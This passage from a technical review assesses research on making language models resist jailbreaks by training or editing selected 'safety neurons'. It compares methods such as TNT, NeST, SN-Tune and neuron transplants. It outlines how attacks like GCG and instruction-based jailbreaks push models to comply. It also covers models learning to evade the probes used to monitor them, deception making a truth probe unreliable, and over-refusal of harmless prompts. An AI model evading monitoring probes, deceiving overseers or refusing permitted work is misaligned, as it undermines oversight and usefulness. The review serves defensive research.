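On the English attacks, training on several families worked well. Gemma's safe rate on DAP reached 92% after training on the other three attacks, compared with 71% at best after training on one. The improvement may come from the variety of attacks or from the larger training set, which had three times as many examples. Training on 300 examples of a single attack would help to separate these effects. After training on three attacks, 8% to 12% of DAP attacks still succeeded, depending on the model.

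### GCG prompts and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues also changed both the attack and the requests between training and testing. They trained models on a single attack with AdvBench requests and tested them on GCG prompts made from the 200 HarmBench requests. The safe rate was 91.5% to 99.0% for Qwen and 97.0% to 98.0% for Llama 3, depending on the training attack.

GCG optimises the text it adds to a prompt against a particular model's weights, so it matters which model the team attacked. If it was the tuned model, the test was adaptive and the result is impressive. If it was the original, some prompts may have failed only because tuning had changed the weights they relied on. The paper doesn't specify which model was attacked or give a score for the untuned models. The team seems to have generated one set of prompts and then run it on the finished models, which suggests a fixed test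 rather than an adaptive one.

The comparison with LoRA helps a little. Qwen models trained with LoRA on the same data had safe rates of only 46.5% to 48.5%, so the GCG prompts still worked on some altered versions of Qwen, and TNT evidently did more than disrupt the prompts. The LoRA versions of Llama 3 had safe rates of 93.5% to 98.5%, so the prompts may have been too weak against that model to test either method well.

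Qwen scored best on GCG after training on Jailbroken, which had transferred worst in Gemma. One possible reason is that GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, while Jailbroken prompts contain a direct instruction to do so. A held-out attack can therefore work much like one used in training even if its prompts look different, so developers should consider how an attack works as well as how its prompts read.

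*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* gives similar results for masked LoRA in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. GCG's success rate fell from 10.4% to 0.3%, and that of ImgJP, an image-based attack, fell from 11.7% to 0.2%. BAP, which alters the image and text together, was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 12.7% to 4.0%. All three attacks succeeded less than 13% of the time before the repair, so this was not a severe test.

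Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed adaptive ones, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that this limitation applies to its own results. A high rate of safe responses on held-out prompts therefore does not show how well a model would withstand someone who can study and attack the repaired version.

### Shared neurons, or simply more relevant ones

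If different attacks exploit the same neurons, training those neurons might protect against several attacks at once. Shi and colleagues tested this in Gemma with three attacks, DeepInception, DAP and MultiJail. Their selector identified 136 neurons for all three attacks and 1,399 for only one of the three. They trained the 136 shared neurons and, in a separate run, 136 neurons drawn at random from the 1,399. The safe rate on DAP was 93.08% after training the shared neurons and 65.19% after training the attack-specific ones.

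Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack-specific neurons include "interference neurons", which interfere with each other when a developer trains them together. But the shared neurons and the random sample also differ in how many neurons are relevant to each attack. All 136 shared neurons are relevant to DAP. The random sample covers less than a tenth of the 1,399, and if the three attacks contributed equally, only about 45 of the sampled neurons are relevant to DAP, while the other 90 or so are on the lists for DeepInception or MultiJail.

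The team's main TNT results offer a rough check because they include Gemma runs with different numbers of trained neurons selected for a single attack. The table shows safe rates from both experiments, in percent.

| Neurons trained | Relevant to each attack | DeepInception | DAP | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.04 | 58.85 | 76 |
| 136 attack-specific | About 45 | 84.23 | 65.19 | 72 |
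| 113 selected for the attack | 113 | 90.38 | 80.58 | 96 |
| 136 shared | 136 | 96.35 | 93.08 | 100 |
| 225 selected for the attack | 225 | 97.31 | 98.85 | 100 |

On DeepInception and DAP, the safe rate rises steadily with the number of relevant neurons, and the attack-specific sample's rate is what one would expect for about 45 relevant neurons. The results can therefore be explained without interference. MultiJail was the only test on which the safe rate fell below the rate with no training, by two answers out of about 50.

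This comparison doesn't rule out interference. The rows come from separate experiments, and each shared neuron may also matter more, since it was selected for three different attacks. A better test would train all the neurons specific to DAP, then repeat the training with the neurons specific to the other attacks included. Adding these neurons should lower the safe rate on DAP if they interfere, but change it little if the simpler explanation is right.

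Developers with a small training budget could reasonably start with the shared neurons. But these neurons are shared by only three known attacks, and a fourth could depend on different ones. For example, the neurons NeuroBreak found for AutoDAN mattered much less for TAP.

### Transfer between languages

A repair made in English should also work for requests in Thai or Bengali, which may come from people who are not trying to disguise anything. Zhao and colleagues doubt that safety transfers in this way. They found safety neurons separately for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and measured the overlap between languages $x$ and $y$ as

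$$\mathrm{overlap}(x,y) = \frac{|N_x \cap N_y|}{|N_y|},$$

where $N_x$ is the set of safety neurons for language $x$. The overlap was typically below 30%, from which they conclude that safety capabilities do not transfer between languages.

That conclusion goes too far. If safety neurons make up 0.5% of a model, two random lists of that size would overlap by about 0.5%, so even a 20% overlap would be 40 times what chance predicts. The selector also drops any neuron that misses the threshold on even one query, which can make two lists look more different than they are. Zhao and colleagues also did not test whether training in one language helps in another, and a low overlap does not rule that out.

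Other selectors find more overlap. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* reports overlap in Qwen3 of 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. Neurons found with German or Chinese requests also reduced attack success in French and Spanish, and the German ones worked better. Sometimes neurons found in another language worked better than those found in the target language.

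The strongest evidence that languages share safety neurons comes from disabling them. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the attention neurons of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, in English and six other languages. They disabled the safety neurons that each language shared with English. Across two sets of harmful requests in the other languages, the attack success rate rose by 9 to 12 percentage points in Qwen3 and by about 6 in Llama 3.1. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it by less than 1.5 points.

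Zhang, Xie and colleagues infer that other languages depend strictly on the English neurons for refusal, but their results suggest a weaker dependence. Disabling all of each language's safety neurons raised attack success by 26 to 33 points in Qwen3 and by 36 to 37 in Llama 3.1, averaged across languages including English. The shared neurons account for roughly a third of that effect in Qwen3 and a sixth in Llama 3.1, though there are also fewer of them.

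The team then trained only the English safety neurons, using 802 English jailbreaks paired with refusals, along with translations of both into the other languages. They report that this made the model safer in the other languages and worked better than existing methods. The result suggests that training neurons found in English can improve safety in other languages, but since the training data included translations, it doesn't suggest that English data is enough.

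Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, strengthened English safety neurons without training by multiplying their activations. This reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the effect varied widely. They found that languages with plenty of training data share more safety neurons with one another than with languages with little. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which gives lower numbers than Zhao and colleagues' formula. If two lists of 100 neurons have 30 in common, their overlap is 30% by that formula but 30/170, or 18%, by the Jaccard index.

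Liang and colleagues reasoned that amplifying neurons cannot help much if a harmful request in another language activates them in the wrong pattern. They therefore calculated a change to the safety neurons' weights that makes such requests produce activations closer to those of English ones, while keeping activations on harmless requests nearly the same. They tested the change on 313 harmful requests in each language. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, unsafe answers fell from 61 to 27 in Chinese and from 149 to 81 in Japanese, but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali. In Hebrew, unsafe answers rose from 109 to 115 in that model and from 39 to 46 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

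Those increases are small enough to be noise, and five Qwen models improved in all six languages with figures in the main results. Even so, an average over languages would have hidden the lack of any benefit in Hebrew.

Shi and colleagues report almost no transfer from the English attacks to MultiJail, but training Gemma on MultiJail's Chinese questions and refusals raised its safe rate on all three English attacks. The Chinese-only rule does not affect those scores.

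### When the probe stops measuring harm

A developer can also overfit to the probe used to diagnose the model. Suppose harmful requests have the hidden state $(2, 1)$ and harmless ones $(-2, -1)$, and a probe classifies a request as harmful when the first coordinate is positive. Training the model against this probe could move the harmful requests to $(-2, 1)$. The probe would then classify every request as harmless, although the model might answer just as harmfully as before and a new probe would still separate the two kinds of request by the second coordinate.

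*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes this happening in real models. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that could no longer refuse and a Mistral model that had never learned to, and trained each to move its activations to the harmless side of a probe. When they kept the probe fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the models' answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful.

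Newly fitted linear probes could still detect harmfulness in the models trained with updated probes. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. A similar experiment on dishonesty gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The probe used to guide training can therefore become useless even though the information it was meant to detect is still available.

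However, these checks used answers from an existing dataset, not the tuned models' own answers, which had changed in unexpected ways. At most 1% of the models' own answers were explicit refusals. Many were garbled, and one model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a recipe. The probe penalised harmful activations but gave the models no example of a good answer.

How the developer uses the probe also matters. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried two ways of using a probe to make a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 less toxic. In the first, they added the probe's score to the training loss, so the gradient passed through the probe and training could lower the score by changing the hidden states directly. The probes used in training then had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning, while new probes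 reached 0.96 to 0.97. This suggests that the model learned to evade the original probes slightly, though the penalty also did little to reduce toxicity.

In the second, the probe only chose which of several answers the model should prefer, so the gradient did not pass through it. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98, and new probes scored 0.93 after training with one probe and 0.99 after training with ten. When a text classifier chose the answers instead, new probes scored 0.77, while older probes that were not used in training scored 0.87. A probe fitted to the current model should normally do at least as well as an old one, so the 0.77 is probably unreliable. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

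Using probes to choose neurons or prompts, as *NeST* and NeuroBreak do, is closer to the second case. The model has less opportunity to learn to evade the probe, but fine-tuning can still shift the hidden states and make the probe inaccurate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a truth probe that scored 0.261, well below chance, after reinforcement learning that never optimised against it.

A probe can score below chance even if the model still has the information. The probe may have learned something else that coincided with the truth in its training data, such as the answer the model was supposed to give. Once the model learns to deceive, that answer becomes the opposite of the truth, and the probe's predictions appear reversed. Safety probes can have the same problem. If a chat model refuses every harmful request in the probe's training data, the probe may have learned to detect either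 harm or an approaching refusal. Testing it on successful jailbreaks, where the request is harmful but the model does not refuse, would help show which one it detects.

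## How much the choice of neurons contributes

A model may refuse more after targeted tuning because the developer trained the right neurons, or because training on refusals works regardless of which neurons the developer trains. To separate these explanations, researchers can repeat the training with the same examples and the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Few studies include this control, and their results conflict.

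### Training random neurons

Shi and colleagues compared their selected neurons with random ones before their main experiments with TNT. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for six passes on harmful queries paired with safe answers, updating only the neurons their selector had picked. The safe rate rose from 68.9% to 100%. Training three random sets of the same size instead gave safe rates of 42.5%, 81.9% and 72.9%, which average slightly below the untrained model's rate. In the main experiments, they trained three random sets of neurons in each of their four models and report that the results were about the same as for the untuned models or worse.

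The 39-point spread between the best and worst random sets shows why one random set is not enough. The random sets also differ from the selected set in more than their relevance to safety, which weakens the control. Shi and colleagues matched the number of neurons but not the layers, and their selected neurons are mostly in the middle layers. The selected neurons are probably also more active. This matters because TNT changes only value vectors, so training a rarely active neuron achieves little. The selector avoids such neurons because it scores neurons by their influence on the model's answer, whatever that answer is. A closer control would run the same selector on harmless prompts and train the neurons it picks. If that worked as well, it would suggest that TNT needs influential neurons, but that they don't have to be safety neurons.

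*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* compares its selected neurons with a layer-matched random control, which has the same number of neurons in each layer. The researchers trained a masked LoRA correction on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, once with the selected neurons and once with the random ones. The table shows attack success on harmful requests in ten languages.

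| Training | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.71% | 19.57% |
| LoRA, all neurons | 7.22% | 6.88% |
| Masked LoRA, random neurons | 7.66% | 7.34% |
| Masked LoRA, selected neurons | 6.19% | 5.47% |

Tuning random neurons achieved 94% of the reduction from tuning the selected ones on image prompts and 87% on text prompts. The remaining difference is about 37 of 2,520 answers on image prompts and 48 of 2,560 on text prompts, and the paper lists only one random seed. Nearly any neurons would have produced most of the reduction here, although the researchers call the selected ones "irreplaceable" targets for tuning.

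The choice of neurons mattered much more when the researchers switched neurons off than when they trained them. Switching off the selected neurons raised attack success to 51.2% on image prompts and 58.4% on text prompts, while switching off random neurons left it at 26.1% and 20.7%. The selector had therefore found neurons that Qwen's existing refusals rely on. But training can also build refusal through other neurons, so the neurons that matter most before training aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

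Several differences could explain why training random neurons worked in this study and failed in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The mask covered up to 3% of the feed-forward neurons in every layer, whereas TNT trains less than 0.3% of those in Llama 2. The training set had thousands of examples instead of 100 per attack. The correction also changed $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, which determine when a neuron is active, so training could make neurons respond to harmful requests even if they hadn't before. The choice of neurons probably matters most when a developer trains very few neurons on very little data, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

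### Side effects of random neurons

The benefit of selecting neurons may be clearer in refusals of harmless prompts than in attack success. *ACTR* (2026), which trains reasoning models so that their answers follow the safety judgements in their written reasoning, also includes a random control on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Training random neurons raised the refusal rate on harmless *XSTest* prompts from 4.4% to 52.0%. Training the selected neurons raised it only to 6.4%, and that model also refused more of the unsafe requests. The researchers accept that sparse updates can help by themselves, but argue that selection improves the balance between safety and usefulness.

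The vision-language study doesn't test this. Qwen refused 2% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts after the researchers tuned the selected neurons, but for the random neurons they report only attack success. They also ran the random control only on Qwen, where ordinary LoRA had not reduced general ability. The mask helped most in LLaVA, where it prevented a large loss of general ability. A random mask of the same size might have protected LLaVA just as well, because it too would have left most of the model unchanged.

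### Removing the neurons a selector ranks lowest

Eswar and colleagues tested selectors without any training. Their audit ranks the rows of every attention and feed-forward matrix by importance, then sets a fixed share of the rows to zero. If the selector is accurate, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage, and removing the highest-ranked rows should ruin the model. They measure damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

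They compared seven selectors. Mean activation ranks a row by the average size of its output. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. Integrated gradients (IG) is the general method that Shi and colleagues adapted for open-ended answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output, dividing the credit at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The consensus method averages the ranks from LRP and IG. Of the other two selectors, one ranks rows by the size of their weights alone and the other ranks them at random.

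The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 30% of its rows removed. Rank correlation compares the ranking from 8 text samples with the ranking from 128, and a value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Selector | Rank correlation | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
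| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

A selector can rank neurons consistently and still rank them wrongly. Mean activation gives almost the same ranking whichever samples it uses, yet removing its low-ranked rows raises Llama 3's perplexity to 139,874, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. LRP is the least stable of the five selectors with a measured correlation, but its low-ranked rows are far safer to remove.

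Mean activation may have failed partly because all the rows were ranked together. Some matrices produce smaller outputs than others, so the lowest 30% could include most of a matrix essential to the model. Zhao and colleagues use a single threshold for attention and feed-forward neurons, which raises a similar problem.

Removing 30% of the rows does a lot of damage even with the better selectors. With the consensus method, average accuracy on eight language tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.39, not far above the roughly 0.3 that ruined models score. When only 10% were removed, accuracy was about 0.58 with both IG and the consensus method. Eswar and colleagues also report the gap between the two perplexities, but this is less informative because perplexity means little once the model has collapsed. For example, mean activation has a large positive gap, although removing either set of rows ruined the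 model.

### Installing refusal without fine-tuning

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tested whether selectors can find rows that matter specifically to refusal. They looked for rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests, because removing those should make it refuse. These rows differ from safety neurons, which support refusal.

For each prompt, the team measured how strongly the model favours opening words of refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over compliant ones such as "Sure". LRP or IG then estimated how much each row contributed to that preference. The score for row $i$ is

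$$S_i = P_i^{\text{harmful}} - P_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda L_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the row's percentile rank within its layer for promoting compliance, $L_i$ is its rank for importance to ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. A row with ranks of 0.9 on harmful prompts, 0.3 on matched harmless prompts and 0.4 on ordinary text scores $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The team computed the scores from 64 matched pairs of prompts and set the highest-scoring rows to zero.

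Before the edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused between 2.4% and 48.8% of harmful prompts, depending on the subject. After the edit, it refused 82% to 95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. Selecting rows at random gave refusal rates of 5% to 38% across the five subjects. Selecting rows by mean activation made the model less safe, cutting refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

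The edit had serious side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because they tend to trigger refusals, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points after the hate and crime edits. For medical and legal requests, the team had to remove up to about 10% of the rows, which reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero and MMLU accuracy by about 45 points. The reported refusal rates are also the best from at least 36 combinations of settings, so they somewhat overstate the edit's effectiveness.

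The team removed random rows from the same layers to check that the particular rows matter and not just their layers. They used three random sets for each subject and ran this control on one model with one selector, LRP.

| Subject | Rows removed | Refusals, LRP's rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
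| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The largest differences are the least convincing. In the two smaller Llama models, removing 10% of rows at random raised perplexity from below 20 to more than 7,000, so the models could no longer write normal text. The same probably happened in the random controls for medical and legal requests, and gibberish doesn't count as refusal. Removing the rows LRP selects avoids some of this damage because its score protects rows that ordinary text needs. A better control would remove random rows that matter as much to ordinary text as the ones LRP selects. The crime test removed only 2% of the rows, and its difference of 66 points is too large to dismiss, but some of it may still reflect damage.

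Fine-tuning installed refusal whether LRP or IG selected the rows, even though the two methods selected largely different ones. The Jaccard index between their top 1% of rows was only 3% to 6%, which means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one list were also in the other. Two random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.5%. IG did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but the two methods were even on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models.

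Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to produce it. That would help explain why random neurons trained so well in the vision-language study. The audit can't show which neurons to train, because it only removes rows. A row that is useful to remove may be a poor target for fine-tuning, and vice versa.

### Whether NeST selects the same neurons each time

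*NeST* tests whether the selection of neurons is stable but doesn't test removing them. Across ten text models, the neurons selected with different random seeds had an average Jaccard index of 76.8%. When the researchers changed the harmful prompts instead, the average was 90.2%. If the lists being compared are equally long, they share about 87% and 95% of their neurons, respectively. The researchers take this as evidence that the neurons respond to harm in general and not to one dataset.

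In the audit, mean activation was even more stable and still failed, which is a reason for caution. The dataset test also used the same harmless prompts throughout. If the probe separates harmful prompts from reasoning problems partly by style, two collections of short harmful questions could lead it to the same wrong neurons. Changing the harmless prompts as well would make the test more demanding, and switching the neurons off would show whether refusal depends on them.

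The overlap figures also describe only the original model. *NeuronGuard* (2026) warns that neurons chosen at the start soon become out of date because training changes the model's internal representations, so it periodically refits its linear classifiers and selects the neurons again. *NeST* chooses its neurons once and keeps them for all five passes through the data, and its training evidently still worked.

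### NeST against other training methods

*NeST* has the broadest comparison of training methods, covering ten text models from four families with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its main test uses 1,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, with the classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge. It repeats the evaluation with 1,000 prompts from JailBreakV-28k and with another judge, Llama Guard 3. The table gives average attack success.

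| Training | Main test | Second prompt set | Second judge | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 7,617 million |
| *NeST* | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 0.4 million |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.1 million |
| Circuit breakers, original data | 27.1% | 28.1% | 14.1% | 29 million |
| Circuit breakers, extra data | 61.9% | 53.1% | 26.0% | 29 million |
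| SN-Tune | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% | 116 million |

Full fine-tuning on the same 20,000 examples selects no neurons, yet it was as safe as *NeST* on every test. The data alone can therefore account for the drop in attack success. *NeST* adds the ability to get nearly the same result with a tiny update.

Even this doesn't show that the update has to target safety neurons, because *NeST* has no random-neuron control. The closest evidence is that average attack success halved, to 0.54%, when the researchers loosened the probe's threshold. That change would select about 17 times as many neurons if the probe's weights followed a bell curve. If precision mattered most, adding neurons with weaker links to harm should not have helped. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern: NeuronTune protected the model better as they added safety neurons. Adding utility neurons instead also made the model safer,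 though by less. Training more neurons evidently helps even when some of them have little to do with safety.

LoRA did worse than *NeST* on the main test despite training about ten times as many parameters in the same feed-forward layers. This might suggest that *NeST* puts its update in a better place, but the two methods shared the same optimisation settings, and LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than methods that change weights directly. LoRA's set-up also seems to have varied between models. The paper lists 0.5 million LoRA parameters for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 18.8 million for the 14-billion-parameter version, which is far too large a difference if both used rank-1 corrections to the same matrices.

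*NeST*'s advantage over LoRA nearly disappears with the second judge. LoRA was safer on four of the ten models, and without the smallest Llama its average attack success rate would be 3.4%, compared with 3.9% for *NeST*. The judges' results sometimes differ sharply. After *NeST*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an attack success rate of 0.0% with Qwen3Guard and 11.0% with Llama Guard. This may be because the main test counts an attack as successful only if the classifier labels the answer unsafe and the answer contains no explicit refusal, which favours models trained to use refusal phrases.

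The results for circuit breakers and SN-Tune are hard to trust. Giving the circuit-breaker method extra harmful prompts made the models less safe than they were with no defence. The researchers suggest that the method learns to suppress only the harmful behaviour it saw in training, which would explain a weak defence but not why the models became less safe. They added the new prompts without enlarging the set of ordinary examples that balances them, and they stopped training after at most 150 steps, so the method may have been badly tuned.

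SN-Tune left seven of the ten models more vulnerable on the main test. The paper does not give the data or number of passes used to train SN-Tune. It lists 599 million trained parameters for Phi-4-mini, about 16% of that model, although Zhao and colleagues designed SN-Tune to train less than 1%. With Llama Guard as the judge, SN-Tune reduced average attack success from 17.0% to 11.2%, so even the direction of its effect depends on the judge. These scores cast doubt on SN-Tune's near-perfect original results, but they provide little evidence about whether its way of choosing neurons is worse. A fair test would train SN-Tune's neurons and *NeST*'s neurons on the same 20,000 examples.

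The comparison also leaves out side effects, where selecting neurons might help most. *NeST* measures its own method's losses on MMLU and ARC, but does not run these benchmarks on the models trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA. *NeST* argues that the small losses show that the model does not over-refuse, since the benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer, but refusals could therefore have caused some of the losses. Its direct measure of over-refusal uses Natural Reasoning, the source of the harmless training examples, and would probably miss the kind of failure that *ACTR* found after training random neurons.

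LLM-Fuzzer, the only attack tested that adapts to the model, was too weak to reveal much. It repeatedly alters jailbreak prompts and uses the model's answers to decide which versions to pursue. It succeeded on only 0.78% of 20,000 queries against the untreated Phi-4, compared with 25.2% for the fixed WildJailbreak prompts. Its success rate fell to 0.03% after *NeST*. The researchers leave out gradient-based attacks such as GCG because outsiders cannot get a hosted model's gradients, but an attacker could optimise prompts on an open-weight model and then try them on the hosted one.

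### TNT against LoRA

Shi and colleagues compared TNT with LoRA corrections that train the same number of parameters on the same examples. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of neurons, but they accepted only Chinese answers on MultiJail, which distorts the averages because the Llama models still answered in English after most of the LoRA runs. The table gives average safe rates on all four attacks and without MultiJail.

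| Model | LoRA rank | Four attacks: LoRA | Four attacks: TNT | Three attacks: LoRA | Three attacks: TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 2 | 46.6% | 95.8% | 34.7% | 95.1% |
| | 4 | 55.3% | 97.2% | 44.4% | 96.9% |
| | 8 | 69.9% | 97.9% | 62.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | 2 | 72.7% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| | 4 | 75.2% | 98.1% | 73.6% | 97.4% |
| | 8 | 78.3% | 98.9% | 77.1% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 2 | 44.1% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.5% |
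| | 4 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| | 8 | 71.8% | 91.5% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2 | 65.3% | 93.4% | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| | 4 | 92.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

On Llama 3, TNT's lead at the smallest budget shrinks from 28 points to 4, and there is a tie at the next budget. On Llama 2, TNT leads only at the smallest budget and is slightly behind at the other two. Choosing neurons therefore gave the larger models little or no advantage on the English attacks once the developer could train a few million parameters.

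Llama 3 reached this level without training when Shi and colleagues tested Self Reminder, which adds a system prompt telling the model to answer responsibly. The model's average safe rate on the three English attacks was 99.9%, but it refused 27% of harmless queries, compared with 8.25% after TNT. Shi and colleagues do not report LoRA's over-refusal rate or its effect on general ability, so TNT could still have an advantage over LoRA on those measures.

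On the two smallest models, TNT's lead remains large at every budget except the smallest one on Gemma, where it is about nine points. The lead also held for new HarmBench requests inserted into the three English jailbreaks. TNT averaged 97% on both small models, while LoRA averaged 67% on Qwen and 81% on Gemma. On the two Llama models, the difference was two points or less.

The selected neurons may explain TNT's lead, but so may the training settings. Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, whereas the vision-language study used a rate 30 times higher for its LoRA corrections. On the small models, LoRA's safe rate was still rising with each increase in rank, which would be expected if LoRA had not trained enough. IA3, a method that learns only scaling factors, barely changed Qwen's average safe rate, which went from 43.3% to 43.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute IA3's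 failure to the small number of examples, but a learning rate that is too low would have the same effect. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would show how much of TNT's lead comes from the neurons.

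## Whether the repair survives later changes to the model

Developers often fine-tune a repaired chat model again for a particular task, such as solving maths problems or sorting news articles. If its weights are public, anyone can change it. New training can accidentally weaken refusal, and a model that relies on a few neurons to refuse can stop refusing if somebody disables them.

### Why harmless training data can weaken refusal

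Zhao and colleagues trained two chat models on the GSM8K maths problems and then tested them on harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused all the requests before the maths training but answered 41% afterwards. For Mistral, the share answered rose from 36% to 79%. The starting figures match the paper's results for plain requests, so the test probably did not include jailbreaks.

The team suggests that the damage comes from neurons that serve both safety and general language. The dot product of gradients, which can score training examples, also shows why such neurons would matter. If $w_i$ stands for the weights of neuron $i$, a small step on the new task changes the loss on refusals by approximately

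$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{ref} \approx -\eta\sum_i \nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}_{ref}\cdot\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}_{task},$$

a sum over neurons. If a neuron matters to only one of the two tasks, one of its gradients is close to zero and it adds almost nothing to the sum. A shared neuron raises the refusal loss when its two gradients point in opposing directions, and the maths data contains no refusals to correct this.

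Such conflicts seem to be common. *NeuronGuard* compared the two gradients while training a Llama model to classify film reviews by sentiment, and found that they pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of the steps.

### RSN-Tune: keeping refusal out of shared neurons

Zhao and colleagues' RSN-Tune prepares a model for later training by tuning only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. Training the model on maths should then mainly change other neurons. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered and the maths score, also in percent, after the maths training.

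| Preparation | Llama 2: harmful | Llama 2: maths | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.5 | 79.0 | 63.4 |
| SN-Tune | 38.0 | 27.2 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| RSN-Tune | 26.0 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 63.2 |

SN-Tune had stopped Mistral from answering any plain harmful requests, but the maths training undid most of that repair. RSN-Tune preserved much more safety with almost no loss in maths performance. Even so, both models ended up less safe than before any tuning, when they had answered 0% and 36% of the requests.

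Zhao and colleagues blame the remaining damage on the shortage of safety neurons outside the foundation set. Another possible cause is that the maths training can change the neurons that RSN-Tune trained and the inputs they receive from earlier layers. The team did not try training random neurons outside the foundation set, which would show whether avoiding shared neurons alone is enough.

### Repairing the model after the new training

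Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety neurons during the new training does not protect a model against fine-tuning attacks, as Yi, Zheng and colleagues noted in *NLSR* (2025). Yi and colleagues instead let the new training go ahead and then replace damaged neurons with copies from a safer reference model.

They build the reference model by exaggerating the effect of preference training. If $W_0$ is a weight before preference training and $W_a$ is the same weight afterwards, the reference weight is

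$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0).$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.9$, a weight that had moved from 1.0 to 1.2 would continue to 1.38. They locate the safety neurons in this reference model and compare them with the same neurons in the fine-tuned model. They then copy the reference versions into some of the fine-tuned model's layers, favouring those that changed most. These steps require no further training.

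The team tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after training it to classify sentiment. Because 5% of the training examples were deliberately harmful, this was a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. The transplant cut harmful answers from 56.6% to 20.4%, and accuracy on the task stayed at about 95%. Transplanting random neurons cut harmful answers only to 46.1%.

The choice of neurons mattered more here than when researchers trained masked LoRA corrections. This is likely because training can make randomly chosen neurons support refusal, while transplanting a neuron only copies what it already does in the reference model.

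The exaggeration also helps reduce harmful answers. On two other tasks, the rates of harmful answers were 44.4% and 41.5% after transplants from an ordinary aligned model, compared with 29.9% and 25.1% after transplants from the exaggerated one. This difference accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The main results list lower rates of 19.7% and 15.4% for the same two tasks under what appear to be the same settings, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

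Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, also repair the model without training, but they alter the new task's LoRA correction. They subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get $\Delta$, the change that turned one into the other, and compute

$$W_{safe} = \frac{\Delta\Delta^{\top}}{d},$$

where $d$ is a dimension of the matrix. Multiplying part of the correction by $W_{safe}$ strengthens it in the directions where $\Delta$ is large and weakens it elsewhere. The team does this only for the selected safety neurons, which involves about 5% of the parameters. The directions are not purely about safety, because $\Delta$ also includes everything else the model learned in becoming an assistant.

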